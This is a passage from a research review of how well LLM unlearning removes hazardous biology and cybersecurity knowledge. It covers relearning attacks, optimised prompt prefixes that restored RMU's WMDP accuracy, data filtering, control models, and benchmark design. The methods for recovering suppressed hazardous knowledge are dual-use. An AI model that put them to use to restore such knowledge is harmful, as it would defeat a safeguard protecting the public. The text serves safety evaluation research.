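where $a_u$ is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining and $a_o$ is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For RMU and two other methods, $R$ was at least 88% on dates of twentieth-century events, on MMLU, and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Because $R$ also counts lucky guesses, it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an $R$ of 88% would correspond to 79% of its above-chance accuracy.

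The exception was their fourth dataset, random birthdays for made-up people, which they had taught the model in an extra round of training. $R$ stayed below 35% for two of the three methods but was high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of that knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from a short extra round of training is more superficial and easier to remove. TOFU teaches its facts the same way, so it may make unlearning look more durable than it would be for virology learned in pretraining.

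Studies agree less about what brings the knowledge back. *BLUR* (2025) reports more recovery when the new training text is closer in subject to the removed material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, repeated the comparison on WMDP, Who's Harry Potter and RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. The texts differed in size, so the models had received unequal amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On TOFU, they found that sentences structured like the forgotten ones restored authors' names better than sentences about the same authors did. But TOFU's questions follow rigid templates, so sentence structure may matter less for WMDP.

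### Methods designed to last

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to survive further training. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the observation that a model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions, which many texts share. Using a linear approximation, the team estimates the fraction of the change along direction $k$ that $T$ steps of further training reverse:

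$$r_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Changes along high-variance directions are undone quickly, which is consistent with the team's measurements, where often more than 90% of the change was reversed. Their method, MCU, therefore removes these directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning objective. They combined it with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, which filters similar directions out of each update, and with MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers perpendicular to their original direction.

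The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining, in a test modelled on Deeb and Roger's.

| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
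| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

After RMU, retraining restored 90%, 62% and 88% of the lost accuracy. After the full combination, it restored only 18%, 9% and 12%, and MMLU accuracy had fallen by less than two points. The combination also had the lowest final accuracy on all three datasets, so there is better evidence that its ranking transfers than there is for most rankings of methods. But two of the datasets come from WMDP, and the team chose a separate setting of MCU for each of them. With one of the other settings they tried, retraining brought biology accuracy back to 36.7% instead of 26.4%.

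*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that an extra training stage after RMU reduced recovery on both WMDP and MUSE, and that the same stage helped on TOFU. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning was less successful, and accuracy on the forgotten facts returned to 58%.

### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text from the WMDP biology forget corpus. They report that the models resisted over ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards could. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even when the new training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training on those articles did not change the filtered models' scores. No model withstood hazardous training combined with a prompt that supplied the relevant facts.

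The team measured this resistance only on variants of the WMDP biology questions, and they took the filter's keywords and the text for further training from the same corpus of papers. They did not filter for cybersecurity or chemistry. Results in those areas could be quite different, because resistance probably depends on how much related knowledge the filter leaves behind, and a cybersecurity filter would have to leave a lot.

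Experiments on medical knowledge give a reason for caution about filtering training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the fifth of the training text most related to medicine for models of up to about one billion parameters. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest filtered model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. When they also trained the model at intervals during pretraining to predict medical text badly, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, or 20 times as many.

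This doesn't contradict the result for biology, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style without learning enough to answer questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the researchers could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Still, a filtered model's resistance in one field, by one measure, is weak evidence about its resistance in another field or by another measure. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, go further and argue that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, even for O'Brien and colleagues' models.

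### When the test teaches the answer

Relearning tests can be misleading if the new training teaches the model what it was supposed to have forgotten. *BLADE* (2026), for example, reports that its method did very well on TOFU but does worse under relearning. However, the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten answers themselves, which would help almost any model give those answers.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the same thing can happen less visibly. They took Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then did significantly better on held-out questions, although it had never learned those facts and so had nothing to recover. The researchers attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset. Someone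 running a relearning test on TOFU could mistake the same improvement for recovered knowledge.

They raise a similar objection to a test in which Łucki and colleagues used an optimised piece of text, placed before each question, to bring RMU's biology accuracy back to 53.9%. The text was 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

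The answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions take about 1,430 bits, so in principle the text had room for them. But Łucki and colleagues optimised the text on six questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to the others could have got in. Feng and colleagues tested such text on a model that had never been through unlearning, and the model's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They had optimised the text on a copy of the model overfitted to the test, so the gain could reflect leaked answers or just better test-taking.

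Results also vary with the task. The optimised text that restored RMU's multiple-choice accuracy left its accuracy on written answers at 26.3%. Hu and colleagues likewise restored RMU's multiple-choice answers but not its sentence completions.

Feng and colleagues propose two principles in response. Under "minimal information injection", testers should add as little information to the model as possible and disclose how much they add. Under "downstream task awareness", they should test the ways people will use the model and report results for each answer format. Feng and colleagues also recommend testing whether the model has memorised particular texts. Finding a memorised text is strong evidence that unlearning failed, but finding none is inconclusive.

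### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Researchers can use a control model, ideally one retrained without the material to be forgotten, to measure how much a model newly learns during a recovery test. They give the control and the unlearned model the same further training and compare their final scores. Suppose the unlearned model rises from 30% to 58%. If the control goes from 30% to 34%, new learning explains about four points of the gain, and most of the rest is probably recovered knowledge. If the control reaches 56%, both models mostly learned the answers from the further training.

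The starting scores also matter because unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to answer questions of any kind, and further training may repair that ability. The gain would then look like recovered knowledge even though the final score was no higher than the control's.

The 31.2% that Deeb and Roger measured on random birthdays is a control of this kind. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds one by training a model on invented facts, then repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. For image generators, *UNO* (2025) found that the comparison with the control can vary by dataset. After relearning, its unlearned models produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control on handwritten digits, but more on faces.

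For WMDP, the filtered models have to serve as the control. In the clearest case, further training on Wikipedia did not raise their scores, so it evidently taught them little hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, so the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge.

### How far each finding transfers

Removal is a claim about every possible way of getting the knowledge back. If $u_A$ is the unlearned model's score after recovery method $A$, and $c_A$ is the control's score after the same method, then removal requires

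$$u_A \le c_A \quad \text{for every } A$$

apart from sampling error. A single method that clearly breaks this condition refutes removal. A method that fails to recover anything leaves all the others untested.

A failed attempt to recover knowledge can be misleading. Li and colleagues reported that an automated search for jailbreaks did not work against RMU, but a modified version of the same search later found optimised text that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. Some failures give no information about the model. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one way of running the further training on TOFU recovered nothing from any model, and another ruined the general abilities of all of them. Deeb and Roger also warn that their test could miss facts that are hidden separately, each in a different place in the model.

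The finding that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge has therefore held for WMDP biology and cybersecurity, TOFU, Harry Potter, MMLU and event dates, across several research teams, base models and measures. Not all of these studies used a control, and the amount of knowledge recovered varies too much to predict one benchmark's result from another's. The random birthdays are an exception to the general finding.

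Claims that a method removes knowledge have much narrower support. The main evidence that filtering resists attempts to recover hazardous knowledge comes from one field, and the main evidence for the best new unlearning methods comes from a few datasets and mostly one kind of test. A developer who applies RMU to chemistry should expect someone to be able to reverse it, but has no comparable grounds for expecting a safeguard that held in biology to hold in chemistry.

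## What a study would have to show before its results could be relied on

The WMDP team warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that used no other benchmark. Researchers who want to support a broader claim can use test theory from psychology and education, where test designers have long had to infer an ability from answers to a limited set of questions. This theory helps them decide which tests to include in a study of unlearning, and how many.

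### Tests that should agree and tests that should not

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) noted that a score reflects both the trait a psychologist wants to measure, such as honesty, and the format of the test, such as a questionnaire or ratings by classmates. Two tests can therefore agree because they measure the same trait or only because they share a format. To find out which, a researcher measures several traits in several formats and compares all the correlations. Tests of the same trait should agree even in different formats (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

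In an invented example, two tests of trait A in different formats correlate at 0.57. Tests of traits A and B correlate at 0.51 if they share a format but at only 0.22 if they do not, so the shared format accounts for much of the 0.51. A researcher who had only the 0.51 might conclude that A and B were closely related.

A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with those of tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske describe a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, generally less than with parts of a test of mental alertness. The data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

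For unlearning, the traits would be knowledge of hazardous biology and knowledge of closely related safe biology. Researchers would apply many unlearning methods, use each test to calculate the share of knowledge removed, and check which tests' shares rise and fall together. Two tests of hazardous biology should agree closely even if one is multiple choice and the other asks for written answers. Each should agree less with tests of safe biology, even those in the same format.

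By this standard, the results of Diamant and colleagues look poor, since most methods reduced performance by similar shares on hazardous and safe questions. The fault could lie with the tests or with the unlearning methods. Testing a model trained from scratch without the hazardous text would help to show which. If it did badly on the hazardous questions and normally on the safe ones, that would mean the tests can separate the two kinds of knowledge and the methods are at fault.

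Campbell and Fiske also treat reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, where agreement between very similar tests shows reliability and agreement between very different tests shows validity. Zephyr did about equally well on the public and the withheld WMDP questions, but both sets had the same writers and format, so the result was mostly evidence of reliability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran similar checks on 56 benchmarks with 53 ordinary models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. When they predicted how closely pairs of benchmarks from three of the concepts would agree, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). A second multiple-choice test could therefore agree with WMDP partly because both are multiple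 choice.

Desai and colleagues caution that general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks at once, and that a concept like safety may have several parts that don't necessarily correlate. In a study of unlearning, general damage to the model would cause the first problem. An aggressive setting lowers every score, so two benchmarks could rank the methods identically just because some methods were applied more aggressively than others. Comparing the methods at the same loss of MMLU accuracy would remove much of this effect.

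### How far a result depends on the benchmarks and base models

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates how much scores would change under other, equally acceptable test conditions. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) illustrates it with an invented writing test in which several raters mark each person's essays on several topics. Real differences between people have a variance of 0.25. Different people do better on different topics, which adds 0.15, and raters disagree about who writes better, which adds 0.04. Everything else adds 0.12. With three topics and two raters, the error variance in each person's average is $0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09$, and the generalizability coefficient is $0.25/(0.25+0.09) = 0.74$.

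In a study of unlearning, methods take the place of people, and benchmarks and base models take the place of topics and raters. Suppose researchers run every method on each of $n_L$ base models and score every resulting model on each of $n_B$ benchmarks. The coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MB}}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ML}}{n_L} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_R}{n_B\,n_L}}$$

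Here $\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between methods in the share they remove, averaged over all acceptable benchmarks and base models. The method-by-benchmark variance, $\sigma^2_{MB}$, is large if some methods do better on one benchmark and others on another. The method-by-model variance, $\sigma^2_{ML}$, is the equivalent for base models, and $\sigma^2_R$ is the remaining variance. $G$ is roughly the correlation to expect between the methods' scores in this study and their scores in a second study that uses different benchmarks and base models, but the same number of each.

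Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 100 for methods, 150 for method-by-benchmark, 30 for method-by-model and 40 for the remainder.

| Benchmarks | Base models | Error variance | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 220 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 167.5 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1 | 77.5 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 47.5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 4 | 23.5 | 0.81 |

Using four benchmarks instead of one raises $G$ from 0.31 to 0.56, while using four base models instead of one raises it only to 0.37. If the method-by-benchmark variance were 10 instead of 150, $G$ would be 0.56 with a single benchmark. In the original example, $G$ cannot exceed $100/130 = 0.77$ with only one base model, no matter how many benchmarks the researchers add.

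This calculation can be roughly repeated for the five methods that Diamant and colleagues tested on two base models, with biology and cybersecurity in place of two benchmarks. For the shares removed on the hazardous questions, the method-by-model variance is about 246, the method-by-field variance is 140 and the remainder is 54. The estimated variance for the methods themselves is negative, which by convention counts as zero, so $G$ is also zero. Five methods, two models and two fields are far too few for firm estimates, and different teams had tuned the methods. Still, these data give no evidence that some of the methods are better in general. The largest variance comes from differences between the base models in how well each method works, which the invented example treated as a minor source of error.

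Studies of other AI tests have found low coefficients too. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that split up a task and call the model several times. The coefficient for a combined safety score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Differences in model rankings between benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the variance. Gringras estimates that the coefficient would reach only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds.

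Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about their preferences using five prompt formats and got a coefficient of 0.35. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats. The study did not involve unlearning, but it shows that a handful of tests can be too few.

Repeating the same test is a poor substitute for adding different ones. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated ratings of short texts by language models. Repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed closely, at about 0.93, but the coefficient for a single rating fell to 0.74 when other models and prompts counted as equally acceptable. Five runs with the same model and prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs divided between two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

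A high coefficient does not establish validity. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated models, which raised the coefficient because the models all shared that preference. If the correct answers in four hazard benchmarks were all too long, the benchmarks' results would agree for the same kind of reason.

### A study of one hazard

A study of hazardous biology could start with the public WMDP questions and add a private test written by people who had no part in writing those questions and had not seen the forget corpus. Both tests must cover the same hazard, or a disagreement between them would be impossible to interpret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises outside evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to define in advance exactly what a test should measure and what it leaves out.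 For this study, the definition would list the steps an attacker has to take and the knowledge each step requires.

The researchers would use the same models and cut-off to screen both tests for shortcut questions, and report scores with and without the flagged questions. They would also ask about the same facts in multiple-choice and written-answer form. Gringras found that removing the answer options raised scores on three of five benchmarks, by almost 20 points in one case. Scores fell by about 9 points on a fourth benchmark and did not change significantly on the fifth. The two formats were also scored differently, so a study needs to check the grader as well as the questions. The institutes' guidance recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026)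 suggests trying a wide range of models as graders in a small pilot before choosing among them.

Questions on safe biology need the same care. They should be about as hard for the unmodified model as the hazardous ones. If that model answers nearly all the safe questions correctly, as with the boundary questions in the study by Diamant and colleagues, moderate damage may not show in the scores.

The researchers would give each method the same number of tuning runs on each base model, using only the public test, and set the same limit on how much MMLU accuracy a method could lose. They would then freeze the models and score them once on the private test. To study a second hazard, they would change the forget corpus and train again with the same settings. A method might fail on the second hazard only because it needed different settings. Tuning it again and reporting that result separately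 would show how much of the failure was due to the settings, but the score with unchanged settings is the better guide for a developer who has no good test for the new hazard.

The study should include a second version of at least one base model, trained from scratch without the hazardous text. Its scores would show how much hazardous and safe knowledge a model lacks when it has never read that text, which is a better target for unlearning than the 25% expected from guessing. This version could also serve as the control when the researchers try to recover the knowledge from the unlearned model. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers should not use either test, or the papers behind it, to build the filter that removes the hazardous text.

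The developer of a very large model may be unable to afford to train a twin. A smaller pair of models could still show whether the tests work, but would not provide a target score for the large model.

Finally, the researchers would publish their predictions and rules for analysis before they open the private test. Gringras registered such a plan and later realised that the questions meant to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not test a safety property. Gringras added new questions in an addendum and used the old ones as a control. Because the original plan was registered, readers can see what changed and when.

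The plan should name each test separately, because an average can hide large differences between tests. In the same study, a scaffold in which several model instances work together lowered safety by an average of 0.8 points across four benchmarks, which was within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. But it lowered the score on one benchmark by 7.6 points and raised it on another by 4.1. A method that removes knowledge as measured by WMDP, but not as measured by the private test, could likewise have a respectable average.

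### How many questions and methods

Suppose two methods leave a model with true accuracies of $p_1 = 30\%$ and $p_2 = 35\%$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate questions for each method, a study needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

questions per method. Fewer are enough if both methods answer the same questions. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the questions, about 940 will do. That saving is not available when comparing one method's accuracy on the public test with its accuracy on the private one, because the questions differ.

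WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, which is close to the required number. Its chemistry set has 408. With separate samples of that size, a study with the same power could detect a difference of no less than about 9 points. With samples of 122, the size of the withheld biology set, the smallest detectable difference is about 17 points.

For a model that started at 65%, a five-point difference in accuracy is a difference of 12.5 percentage points in the share removed. Detecting a five-point difference in the share removed would take about 8,400 questions per method, or fewer if the starting model knew more of the answers.

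These figures assume that the questions are independent samples from a larger pool. If the writers drew five questions from each paper, and results on questions from the same paper correlated at 0.1, the required number of questions would rise by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, to about 1,900. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Any claim about transfer concerns accuracy on the wider population, which has wider margins of error, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the kind of question it represents.

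To show that two tests agree, researchers would have to choose a margin and show that the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, since a small study would usually fail to find one even if it existed. If the true accuracy is 30% on both tests, showing that they agree to within five percentage points takes about 1,440 questions on each. WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 3,668 questions, or at least $55 each. At that rate, a private test of 1,440 questions would cost about $79,000, though biology questions from specialists may well cost more.

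For rankings, the number of methods matters more than the number of questions. The next table gives the approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 between two tests' rankings of the methods.

| Methods ranked | 95% interval around a rank correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.32 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.54 to 0.92 |

With five methods, even a correlation this high is compatible with no agreement. A study needs about 17 to put the lower end of the confidence interval at 0.5. They should be different methods, because RMU applied at ten different strengths would probably produce the same ranking on almost any virology test and would provide little evidence about how RMU compares with NPO.

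Short tests also weaken the correlation. Suppose the methods' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points, and two tests measure the same knowledge. If one test had 1,273 questions and the other 122, their scores would correlate at only about 0.75, because sampling error would reorder some of the methods. A study with 17 methods and a small private test could therefore wrongly conclude that the ranking transfers poorly.

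### Matching the evidence to the decision

Few studies could meet all of these requirements, and not all need to. A paper that introduces a method may claim only that the method beats another on WMDP with a particular base model. One benchmark is enough for that claim, provided the difference exceeds sampling error and both methods were tuned with equal effort. The broader claim that the method is better at removing hazardous knowledge needs results from several benchmarks and base models.

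A company choosing a method for its own product needs results for only one base model. In generalizability theory, the base model is then fixed, and the method-by-model variance counts as a real difference between methods instead of error. In the invented example, $G$ with one base model and four benchmarks rises from 0.56 to $130/177.5 = 0.73$. With one benchmark, it is only 0.41. The company therefore gains a lot from running several benchmarks on its own model and little from published results on other models.

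The company also needs more than a ranking. Whether the best method is good enough depends on the share of hazardous knowledge it removes. A benchmark that makes every method look good adds error to the estimate of that share, even though it doesn't affect the ranking. In Brennan's writing example, counting this extra error lowers the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.68. The company should also test whether the model retains the safe knowledge its customers use, in the format they use it.

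Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough to keep a model from showing harmful knowledge, while privacy law may require removal. Suppression is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, where users cannot retrain it and the company can respond to a new jailbreak, but it does not work for open weights, which anyone can train further.

Releasing a model's weights openly requires the strongest evidence. An average over tests is the wrong summary, because an attacker needs only one way to recover the knowledge. For each hazardous field, the developer would have to show that the model still scores low on independent tests, including practical ones, after determined attempts to recover the knowledge. The developer would also have to compare those scores with those of a model that never had the knowledge.

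The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a similar standard for dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must test their models with methods that match the abilities of likely attackers, such as further training. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result is sound under the test conditions) and external validity (the result also applies outside them). Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed the same requirements for evaluations in the EU. A WMDP score alone, without any attempt to recover the unlearned knowledge, would be weak evidence of external validity for an open-weight model.

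### Public tests, private tests and replication

Even if each question in a public hazard test is harmless, a large set with marked answers could show an attacker which topics matter and which common beliefs are wrong. The WMDP team reduced this risk by asking about proxies for hazardous knowledge and dropping sensitive questions, but the more cautious the question writers are, the less directly the test measures that knowledge. This trade-off is worse for written-answer and practical tests, because a good marking guide has to describe a successful answer.

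The other drawback is contamination. If the questions enter a model's training data, the unmodified model scores too high, and part of the share removed comes only from forgetting the test. Developers can also train or tune on the published questions, as *EvoMU* did. The international network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination.

Keeping test questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. O'Brien and colleagues could find the shortcut questions in WMDP only because the benchmark was public, and nobody outside the WMDP team can check the withheld questions for the same flaw. If only a test's creators can use it, readers have to trust them about both the questions and the results.

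One solution is for an independent institution to hold the questions and run the models itself. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, in which volunteers submit models for testing on data they cannot see. Its first three tasks concern image analysis, and it does not yet include a hazard test, but the same arrangement would suit one. It works well for open-weight models because the institution can download them and keep the questions on its own computers. With a closed model, either the company has to hand over the weights or the institution has to send its questions to the company's servers.

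Whoever holds the private test would have to limit how often each team could submit. A team that submitted several versions and kept the one with the best score would be tuning on the test, even without seeing the questions. Allowing only one submission per method, after its settings were public, would prevent this.

The holder of a private test could publish details such as the number of questions on each topic, the results of screening for questions that can be answered by shortcuts, and which questions, identified only by number, each model got right. Other researchers could then check the arithmetic, calculate margins of error and compare methods on the same questions without seeing them. Outside specialists would still need permission to read the questions to check whether the answer key was correct and whether the questions covered the right hazard. A different institution could write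 a second private test to see whether the result held up.
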